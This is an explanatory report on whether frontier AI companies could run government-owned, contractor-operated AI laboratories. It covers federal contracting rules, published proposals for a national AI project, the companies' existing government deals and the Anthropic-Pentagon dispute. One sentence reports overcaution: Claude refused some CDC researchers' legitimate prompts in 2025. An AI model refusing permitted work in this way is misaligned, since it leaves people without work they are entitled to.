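# Could existing frontier AI companies run government-owned laboratories?

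## What it means to run a laboratory the government owns

Several proposals for putting the most advanced AI under public control raise the question of whether a company that sells AI products could also run a public AI laboratory for the government. The United States has done much of its nuclear and energy research under a similar model, called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO), in which the government owns the site and equipment, and a private organisation employs the staff and runs the work. The model dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, when the University of California agreed to run the government's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's (DOE) seventeen national laboratories now work this way, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated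 heritage*. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run.

The candidates are frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the most capable in the world. Since October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has run its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. A nonprofit foundation controls that corporation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects part of its board. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation listed on the stock market. Meta, which also trains large models, is a listed corporation too. None of these legal forms rules a company out. Honeywell International,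 which has run Sandia since 2017 through a wholly owned subsidiary, is a listed corporation.

### Who owns, who employs, who pays

Under the original arrangement at Los Alamos, the government owned the land, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* describes a similar division of authority, in which the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and public money, while the outside organisation handles day-to-day operations.

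The staff are employees of the contractor, not civil servants, which was a large part of the reason for using a contractor. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017) explains. They can also assert copyright in their work, consult for industry and join start-ups that use the laboratory's technology, according to a presentation at Jefferson Lab, a DOE physics laboratory in Virginia.

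The government owns the laboratory's buildings, but it does not always own the inventions made there. A university operator can normally keep title to its staff's inventions, and the government gets a licence. When the operator is a large company, DOE takes title unless it agrees to waive its claim. Who owns an invention can therefore depend on who runs the laboratory, and the contract has to settle much that the term "government-owned" leaves open.

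The operator spends money on salaries, power and supplies, and the government reimburses the costs its rules allow instead of paying a quoted price. Anything the operator receives above those costs is its fee, or profit. A standard clause in the Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for Procurement Requirements* splits this into a fixed base fee and a performance fee that depends on how the department rates the year's work. A fee is not compulsory. Furman (1988) recounts in *Contracting in the National Interest* that the Bell System, the telephone group under AT&T, ran Sandia on a no-profit, no-fee basis.

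Paying a contractor's costs now goes against general federal policy. An executive order of April 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) requires the agency head's written approval for other contract types above $100 million at the Department of Defense and $10 million at DOE and most civilian agencies. Research and development contracts are exempt. That exemption would presumably cover a laboratory that trained and studied new models, but it might not cover one that mostly served finished models to federal offices. The operator of such a laboratory would then need the agency head, a political appointee, to approve the contract before work began.

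Federal rules on operating contracts require the agency to review each one at least every five years but set no maximum term themselves. In practice, the relationships run for decades. According to its own published history, Sandia National Laboratories has had only three corporate parents since 1949: Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm; Martin Marietta (later Lockheed Martin), from 1993; and Honeywell, from 2017.

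Most contracts end by expiring. The contract for Jefferson Lab was due to expire on 31 May 2025, so DOE prepared a one-year extension and planned a competition whose winner would take over on 1 June 2026, according to the contracting news site ExecutiveGov. The government can also end any contract early "for convenience", without alleging that the contractor did anything wrong.

### The contract and the research center

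"Government-owned, contractor-operated" (GOCO) describes a division of labour, not a legal form. The legal terms are "federally funded research and development center" and "management and operating contract", and both can apply to the same laboratory. For example, the Department of Energy's agreement with the University of California, as of its 1,294th modification, uses both terms for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the university operates.

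Part 17 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the current working text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for federal purchasing), defines a management and operating contract as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a research, production or testing facility on the government's behalf. The facility must primarily serve one or more of the agency's major programs, and the government must own or control it, so a leased building could qualify. DOE can use this kind of contract, as can any other agency with the necessary statutory authority, and the head of the agency must personally authorise each one. The Department of Commerce, which houses the federal center that tests AI models, would need such authority before it could hire an operator this way.

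Part 17 also limits what an agency may hand over. An operator cannot supervise government personnel (except in training), exercise regulatory powers in the government's name, or determine basic government policies. A company running a public AI laboratory therefore could not decide on the government's behalf whether a rival's model may go on sale. This limit is less strict than it looks, because the agency head's authorisation counts as sufficient proof that the contract respects it. A stricter requirement is that, before award, contracting officers must ensure that the government has "broad and continuing rights" to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions when necessary. The reason given in Part 17 is that the government often has limited ability to replace an operator later.

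A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body that an outside organization runs for a federal agency, its sponsor, to meet a long-term need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as well. The 41 FFRDCs received more than $31 billion in federal research money in fiscal year 2024, according to Legis1, which reports on congressional documents. Under Part 35 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a center gets special access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information. In return, it must act objectively and independently in the public interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage.

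A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm may run such a center, but a firm has to do it through an autonomous organisation or an identifiably separate operating unit. The center may not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, or compete for other federal contracts. The ban on competing for contracts does not apply to the firm that owns the operating unit, so an AI company could keep selling to federal agencies while a subsidiary ran the center.

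FFRDC status does not require the government to own the site. The sponsoring agreement, which runs for up to five years at a time, must state who owns the capital assets if the relationship ends. That provision would hardly be needed if the government always owned them. An AI laboratory could therefore be an FFRDC while operating in a company's own data center, on the company's own chips. Public ownership would have to be required separately.

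Before setting up a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the sponsor has to verify that existing sources cannot do the work, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, and have enough expertise of its own to judge the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which proposes an FFRDC for testing AI models, says the process has recently typically taken about 18 months from first announcement. A frontier company could replace its best model more than once in that time. Sponsors also may not let an FFRDC engage in quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorises it. Nobody wrote that rule with AI in mind, and it is unclear whether running a model for a million federal users counts as "production".

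### What the 2025 rewrite changed

These rules are being rewritten. After an executive order of April 2025, the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began posting replacement text part by part, and agencies adopted it through formal permissions to depart from the codified version. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says virtually all agencies have done so. The council proposed permanent versions of Parts 17 and 35 on 18 September 2026. Comments are due by 19 October, and there is no date for final rules.

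The definition of a management and operating contract has barely changed. A facility once had to be "wholly or principally devoted" to an agency's major programs and now must "primarily" serve them. The new text also drops the old section 17.604's criteria for recognising such a contract, which the General Services Administration told its purchasing staff were unnecessary. One criterion was that the work be wholly or substantially separate from the contractor's other business. A university running a bomb laboratory met it easily, while a company whose public and commercial laboratories would both train large language models would have had difficulty. Contracting officers would still have to address conflicts of interest before award, but an objector could no longer cite this criterion to argue that the arrangement doesn't qualify.

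The FFRDC rules mostly moved from one long section (35.017) to their own subpart. A comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows that the old Part 35 also had sections on data, patent rights and title to government property. The new Part 35 has none of these, so an agency planning an AI laboratory would have to find its ownership rules elsewhere in the regulation or write them into the contract.

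### Four roles a company can have

Operating a laboratory is one of several ways a company can work with the government on AI. Calling them all "partnerships" causes much confusion, because the roles differ in who ends up with the asset and who can refuse what.

| Role | What the company does | Who holds the asset | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant recipient | Research the government wants to encourage | The company, subject to the grant's conditions | The company can decline the money; the government can stop paying |
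| Vendor | Sells or licenses a product it also sells to others | The company | The company can refuse uses outside its terms; the government can refuse to buy |
| Development partner | Builds something new together with an agency | Whoever the agreement names; each side often keeps what it brought | Either side, wherever the agreement requires its consent |
| Operator | Runs the government's own facility | The government, at least for site and equipment | The government, on goals and if need be on methods; the company mainly by leaving |

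Part 35 distinguishes contracts from grants by purpose. If the government mainly wants goods or services for its own direct use, it must use a contract. If it wants to stimulate research for another public purpose, it should use a grant or a cooperative agreement, which is a grant with more official involvement. Development partnerships often rely on "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most purchasing rules, so their terms are largely negotiable. The September proposal would add guidance on when agencies may use these agreements for research, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026).

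A vendor is in a strong position because the rules favour buying commercial products without changes. According to Wiley, the proposed text for commercial purchases lets the government ask for documentation of modifications it has paid for, but it gets extra rights in the software only if both sides agree. An agency that licenses a model has no right to demand its weights, the trained numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. A company that operates a government-owned laboratory starts from a weaker position because it does not own what it runs.

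One company can hold several of these roles at once. It could operate a federal computing site and license its commercial model to the same agency for use there. The laboratory would formally be GOCO, but the company would still be a vendor of the model, the asset that matters most.

### An AI laboratory in these terms

The government has always owned the land, buildings, power supply and cooling at GOCO laboratories, so this part of the model transfers easily to AI. The government can also buy the chips, as it does other equipment, but they age much faster than a reactor or an accelerator, and someone has to keep paying for new ones.

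The analogy begins to weaken with training code. When the University of California took on Los Alamos, its staff designed the bomb there, in government buildings and at government expense. A frontier AI company would arrive with part of the work already done, in software and methods that it developed with investors' money and still uses for its commercial models, and it would want to keep them. The government could license them, pay for a separate version, or use only what the staff wrote on site. Data raises the same problem with more parties involved, since a training set may mix the company's own material, text that it licenses from publishers, and government records that nobody may take out of the building.

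Model weights have no good counterpart in the history of government-owned laboratories. If staff train a model from nothing, on government chips and with reimbursed costs, the weights look like a product of the laboratory, and a contract could assign them to the government fairly easily. If the company instead brings in its commercial model and the laboratory trains it further on classified data, the result is a single file in which the company's property cannot be separated from the government's. Each side would have a decent claim to it. The company would worry about handing its main product to a future competitor for the contract, and the government would worry about secrets in a file that someone else partly owns. Unlike a plutonium facility, the weights could also leave with the operator on a storage device.

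The staff would be the company's employees, as at any GOCO laboratory, but they would have stronger ties to it. Sandia's scientists work for a subsidiary that exists to run Sandia, and most of them stayed in their jobs when Honeywell replaced Lockheed Martin. Researchers on assignment from an AI company would have colleagues and career prospects at the parent company, and quite possibly shares in it. If the government changed operators, many of them would probably return to the parent company.

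## Who has proposed it, and what the companies would do in each version

People who want the American government to lead the development of the most advanced AI have written much more about why it should than about what it would hire the existing companies to do. The plan closest to a contractor-operated laboratory would have the Department of Energy own the project and leave the daily work to others, but it doesn't name the contractor. Other plans only imply an operator, and one would have no contractor because it would make the companies part of the government.

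### Merging the companies into a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

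Aschenbrenner is less definite about the legal form. The military might employ the researchers directly, though he doubts it. The relationship with the Department of Defense "might look like the relationship the DoD has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin", or the cloud companies, the AI companies and the government might set up a joint venture. Boeing sells the government aircraft that it designs and builds, while partners in a joint venture would share ownership of whatever they made. Neither arrangement is an operating contract. Lockheed Martin did run Sandia under such a contract until 2017, but Aschenbrenner seems to have its fighter business in mind.

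He concedes in a footnote that his version would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a technology he ranks with weapons of mass destruction. He points out that companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one. That line is hard to draw in AI. A team that trains a model has the finished product as soon as training ends, so a contractor couldn't do the main job without possessing the thing the government wants to control.

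Aschenbrenner also expects the companies in the national effort to return to private products once the most dangerous period is over. He compares them to Boeing, which built bombers with the military in the 1940s and 1950s and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. If so, their investors would want a promise at the start that the companies could use the technology in their own products. An operator of a public laboratory has no such right unless its contract provides one.

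He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive" and leaves the arrangements as "a story for another day". Later writers have used the scenario without settling the arrangements. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a single project under direct government control and discusses how to make it safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say research is still needed on how a national project could "bring in other AI development projects". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They would rather the government did not start such a project, and they rate its risks of war, loss of control over AI and permanent authoritarian rule as high.

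### The Department of Energy as owner

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the advisory firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists and asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They concluded that if a single department has to oversee the project, it will probably be DOE. DOE has little experience with the kind of supercomputer that trains modern AI, but it has long run other supercomputers and knows about infrastructure, security and the control of nuclear materials.

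Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some inside the government, did not think the government could run the project well from day to day. Frontier AI moves too fast, and the government is bad at committing money and technical staff quickly. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to supervising the project at a high level and closely monitoring security, control of the AI systems, and the integrity of the chain of command.

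This is close to how a national laboratory divides the work, but the sections on ownership and funding don't name the organisation that would run the project or the type of contract. They say the project will realistically have to be "a public-private partnership" and will need the AI companies' expertise. A footnote suggests that DOE could sponsor "a consortium of FFRDCs that would oversee the project". The companies would then presumably work under those research centers.

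Keeping the companies out of the supervising role makes some sense, because the independence rules for such centers would be awkward for a business that sells AI models. The footnote avoids that problem but doesn't define the companies' own position. They could be subcontractors of the centers, vendors, or operators of a separate site.

The funding plan moves further from the laboratory model. When Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025, the largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure that year, almost 20% of the federal discretionary budget. They thought the project would cost significantly more than that each year, and doubted that the government could pay for all of it. They therefore proposed that the profits from any model the project could sell securely go back to the private investors, perhaps in proportion to what each company was worth when the companies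 merged. The government would pay directly for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

Private investors would supply much of the capital and take the revenue from sales, instead of the government reimbursing an operator's costs. They would be something like part-owners, and might well own the chips too. Harris and Harris acknowledge "a real risk of regulatory capture" in splitting the revenue by market value. A more basic problem is that an operator with a share of sales has a reason to prefer work that leads to products, even when the government wants something else.

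Harris and Harris don't trust the companies very much, either. They call security at the frontier companies "truly terrible" and say commercial incentives push them to cut corners on controlling their models. They also say some companies filter what they tell officials, and they want national security officials to be able to bypass executives and talk directly to the researchers. An operating contract could help with this, because it gives the government a right to step into the operator's decisions that it doesn't have with a vendor.

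### A lead contractor, on the model of a fighter program

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the companies a more definite job. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, published the paper on a preprint server in July 2025. He proposes that the United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands jointly buy chips, build a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. He bases the proposal on the Joint Strike Fighter program, which developed the F-35. Lockheed Martin was the lead contractor, firms from the participating countries were subcontractors, and allied governments shared the cost in return for some of the work and a place in the queue for aircraft.

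Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, taking them without payment would meet legal and political opposition, and the government has hardly run anything on this scale for decades. He argues that the government would do better with companies that wanted to take part, so they should be "able to profit from frontier AI". In his version, the United States would make the final decisions after notifying and consulting its partners, and American security agencies would look after the site, the networks and staff vetting.

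The companies would be less free to refuse as the project grew. The project would begin with a pilot, for which the partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance because the current one would already be sold. If the pilot went well, the partnership would buy a larger cluster, and then it could absorb the remaining private and national projects. By then, chip makers might give the partnership priority for their best chips, or eventually sell them to nobody else. Belfield says that participants "could always withdraw", but an AI company that left at that stage might not be able to buy the chips it needed to continue alone.

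Belfield proposes a prime contractor, which delivers a product, and only implies an operator. The two jobs would overlap in practice, since somebody has to run the cluster, and he mentions cloud companies' experience of doing that. It is also not entirely clear who would own the cluster, because he wants governments to commit capital but also wants to attract money from technology companies and large investors.

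He is more specific about the trained model. The partnership could keep the weights and let users in the participating countries query the model, or it could transfer the weights securely to licensed organisations, including private companies, that would adapt the model and sell access to it. He compares this transfer to an enrichment plant shipping uranium fuel to power stations. A company could then help train the model inside the project and sell a version of it outside, which would give it an obvious interest in what the project trained next.

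Belfield acknowledges that the Joint Strike Fighter is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven criteria, and the allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and feasibility may matter more than the other criteria.

### Could the government make a company take part?

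Proposals for a national project often rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* says the government could use the act to make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". It also says the president's power over the distribution of supplies might amount to a ban on training frontier models anywhere else. Belfield reads the law more narrowly. He says it mostly requires companies to fill government orders first, and is less useful for directing how they work.

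Both readings could be right, because a company may have to accept a contract and still keep a lot of control over how it does the work. Compelling a company to accept would be enough to get an order of chips or access to a finished model. But running a laboratory takes years of effort from skilled people who can resign. The law gives the government no obvious way to keep them, so a company forced to take the contract would be a poor operator.

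### Turning the companies into public bodies

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose a different trigger in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic filed to list their shares in June 2026. Schneier and Sanders argue that investors may decide the companies can't make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are nearly as good. If that happens, they want the government to turn the companies into "US government agencies producing AI as a public good".

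The proposal would split each company in two. The part that develops models would be "publicly managed, akin to national labs", with oversight by Congress. The part that runs the data centers would work like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would be paid in line with the civil service.

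That last detail separates the plan from nearly all existing national laboratories, which use contractors partly to avoid federal pay limits. The laboratory Schneier and Sanders describe would be closer to the federally run National Energy Technology Laboratory. They accept that people who dislike the pay "can go elsewhere". There might not be many better offers after a crash, but if Google or Meta were still hiring, the new agency could lose much of the talent that made the companies worth rescuing.

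They prefer public operation, but also mention reorganising the companies as research centers at universities, which would be closer to how the University of California has run Los Alamos and Berkeley. Either version depends on a collapse, so the plan wouldn't help a government that wants to hire these companies while they can still raise money.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published on 2 November, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the state to take the companies now, without paying. Some readers had mistaken an earlier version of his argument for a call for a bailout, and he replies that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He names the Defense Production Act as "the lever of victory". However, the other two works describe the act as concerning contracts and supplies, not the taking of companies, and the Fifth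 Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Confiscation would also leave the state with no other party to an operating contract, unless it kept the company intact and in effect signed a contract with itself.

### Leaving the companies in private hands

Other writers expect the government to get most of what it wants without owning anything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, describes a gradual path in which the government first demands information about models and data centers, then attaches conditions to risky training runs and releases. Later it brings selected models into classified work and secure facilities, with priority access to chips and power. Formal nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis. According to the article, the most likely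 result is an industry like defence, where private owners depend on the state and give it priority in an emergency. A takeover is less likely partly because it would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust that nobody could settle quickly.

A contractor-operated laboratory could fit into the third stage. The government would own one secure site, a company would run it, and the rest of the company would carry on as before. This would be a much smaller step than a national project and would not require a merger. The laboratory would also depend on the company for most of its expertise.

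In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, proposes leaving AGI to one or more private corporations whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products, but it would commit not to seize them.

Part of his case is about fairness. He compares ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.89 for the world's wealth and guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so if they owned a national project equally and no one else had a part in it, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. By this measure, even a very unequal stock market spreads ownership of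 AI more widely than an American state project would, though the gap isn't large and the estimate for shares is rough. The argument also applies mainly to a project that replaces the private companies, as the later stages of Belfield's would, because share ownership wouldn't change if one of them ran a public laboratory under contract.

Adam Thierer objects to government control more generally in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He groups outright ownership with "soft" forms such as government equity stakes, and says that both assume AI is too important for competitive markets. He worries that officials would choose which firms deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead. Awarding an operating contract for a frontier laboratory would involve such a choice. Few companies could do the job, and the winner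 would gain federal money, early knowledge of government needs and a closer relationship with the agencies that buy AI. Thierer prefers general regulation and broad-based taxes.

The companies' own positions have been unclear. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. He did not say who would run the project, and OpenAI would be an obvious candidate, though the remark is often taken as support for nationalisation. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want a takeover, at least for now, and that an agreement with the government might reduce the pressure for one.

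### Where the government stood in late 2026

Federal policy has so far concerned access and supervision. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to new models before release. The Cairo Review describes the government under the order as an evaluator, early user and partner, "but not as owner or operator".

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for advanced AI). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The companies agreed to monitor themselves more closely, and the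 government took on no role in their laboratories.

In early October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The Hindustan Times reports that its charter gives it 120 days, which means until at least February 2027, to send the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. Under the charter, the group would also consider whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

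Little in that list points toward a public laboratory. Clayton has said that he expects rules for AI to come out of dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, which is a supervisor's approach. The Hindustan Times names the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission as partners. DOE, the natural sponsor of another national laboratory, isn't among them, although the newspaper's list may not be complete. The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, will coordinate AI investigations and lawsuits and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. As reported, none of these measures offers any company a contract to operate a government laboratory.

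Any such offer would soon have to get past a Democratic Congress. In the November elections the Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, written before all the races were decided. He expects the new majorities, which take their seats in January, to start investigations that could make closeness to Trump look like a bad business decision for the AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has already complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Even DOE, which can already sign operating contracts, would need Congress to pay for a new laboratory.

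## From selling models to running laboratories: the companies' government contracts so far

Several frontier AI companies already supply models to the national laboratories and the military. A vendor could move toward an operator's role in steps, by putting security-cleared staff to work alongside officials, building a model only for government use, leaving a copy of the weights in the government's custody, and finally taking responsibility for a facility. The companies have taken versions of the first three steps, not always in that order, but none of the deals described below makes a company responsible for a facility.

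### Models for the laboratories

The deal closest to the national laboratories' own work, agreed in January 2025, put OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are a shared resource for the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The government owns the computer and a contractor other than OpenAI operates the laboratory, so a copy of the model weights is presumably on a government machine. OpenAI's account doesn't cover who may alter or keep that copy, what the laboratories pay, or whether OpenAI can rule out any uses.

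Anthropic's work for the Energy Department has been more ordinary. In 2025 Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, made Claude available to up to 10,000 of its staff, and Anthropic worked with the NNSA on a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Livermore was a customer, and the NNSA mostly contributed expertise. Neither arrangement gave Anthropic a role in running a laboratory.

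The Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to scientific research, began in November 2025 under DOE's management. In July 2026 the administration extended it to more than 15 agencies and announced $5 billion in federal money. The companies' largest contribution came on 8 October, when eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Of the chip makers, Nvidia pledged $1 billion and AMD $500 million. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, so the three frontier companies pledged about a fifth of the total.

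These pledges are computing credits and software, not cash. The White House did not give a delivery period or explain how it valued them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. If the companies counted the credits at list price, providing them may cost much less than the headline figure. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) calls the consortium that receives them a collaborative hub. The companies contribute to it but do not manage it.

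In July, OpenAI gave more detail about an earlier set of commitments. It offered about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool, or roughly $2,000 each. It also offered researchers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million, about a quarter of the price. The company is subsidising its own product, much as a software firm gives universities cheap licences. Some laboratory leaders also get new models early so that they can prepare their workflows and infrastructure, and that preparation would make the models harder to replace later.

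### Models for the military and civilian agencies

Anthropic went further with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received awards with the same ceiling that summer. The military had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work, since March 2025 through platforms that Anthropic's partners run.

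The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's later lawsuit, gives the best public description of how this works. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Nobody can update the model like ordinary software, because a new version means training a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

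The customer therefore had a working copy that the company couldn't reach, although Anthropic still owned the model. Anthropic could refuse uses only through a usage policy, a list of prohibited uses that customers accept by contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing it. By January 2026 the military's version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. None of this had kept the department's security agency from giving Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

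OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it would operate, and that cleared OpenAI staff would stay involved. If so, OpenAI kept more practical control over its model than Anthropic had. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July, which say that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

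Civilian agencies have mostly bought ordinary access to AI models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, made agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their models for a nominal $1. Anthropic's agreement covered all three branches of government. The commercial versions don't always suit official work. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used ordinary Claude in 2025, it refused some researchers' prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and other suppliers to fix the problem.

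| Deal | Where the model runs and who holds the weights | Who pays | What the company may refuse | Closest step to operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Venado | Government supercomputer, presumably with a copy of the weights | Not public in OpenAI's account | Not public in OpenAI's account | Government custody of a copy |
| Claude Gov for the military | Partners' and military systems; Anthropic cannot reach the deployed copy | The department, up to $200 million | Two uses, by contract only | Dedicated model and customer custody |
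| OpenAI's classified agreement | Cloud, with safety software OpenAI operates | The department | Three uses, by contract and possibly by software | Cleared staff |
| Civilian agency deals | Company or cloud servers; the company keeps the weights | Mostly the company, at first | Uses outside its policy | None |
| Genesis Mission credits | Mostly the companies' own services; the companies keep the weights | Mostly the companies | Amount and kind of access | None |

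The Claude Gov arrangement had gone furthest in separating the model from its maker, yet it was the one that broke down.

### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

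The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the dispute was over who should decide on such uses, not over any planned operation. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential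 to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then said that no military contractor could do even unrelated business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written its justification, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

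The order reached the nuclear laboratories too. The NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. This shows how quickly a laboratory's owner can remove a supplier that provides only one tool. Removing the organisation that employs the whole staff would be much harder.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had denied the company a fair process, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in military use.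 Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and wrote that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

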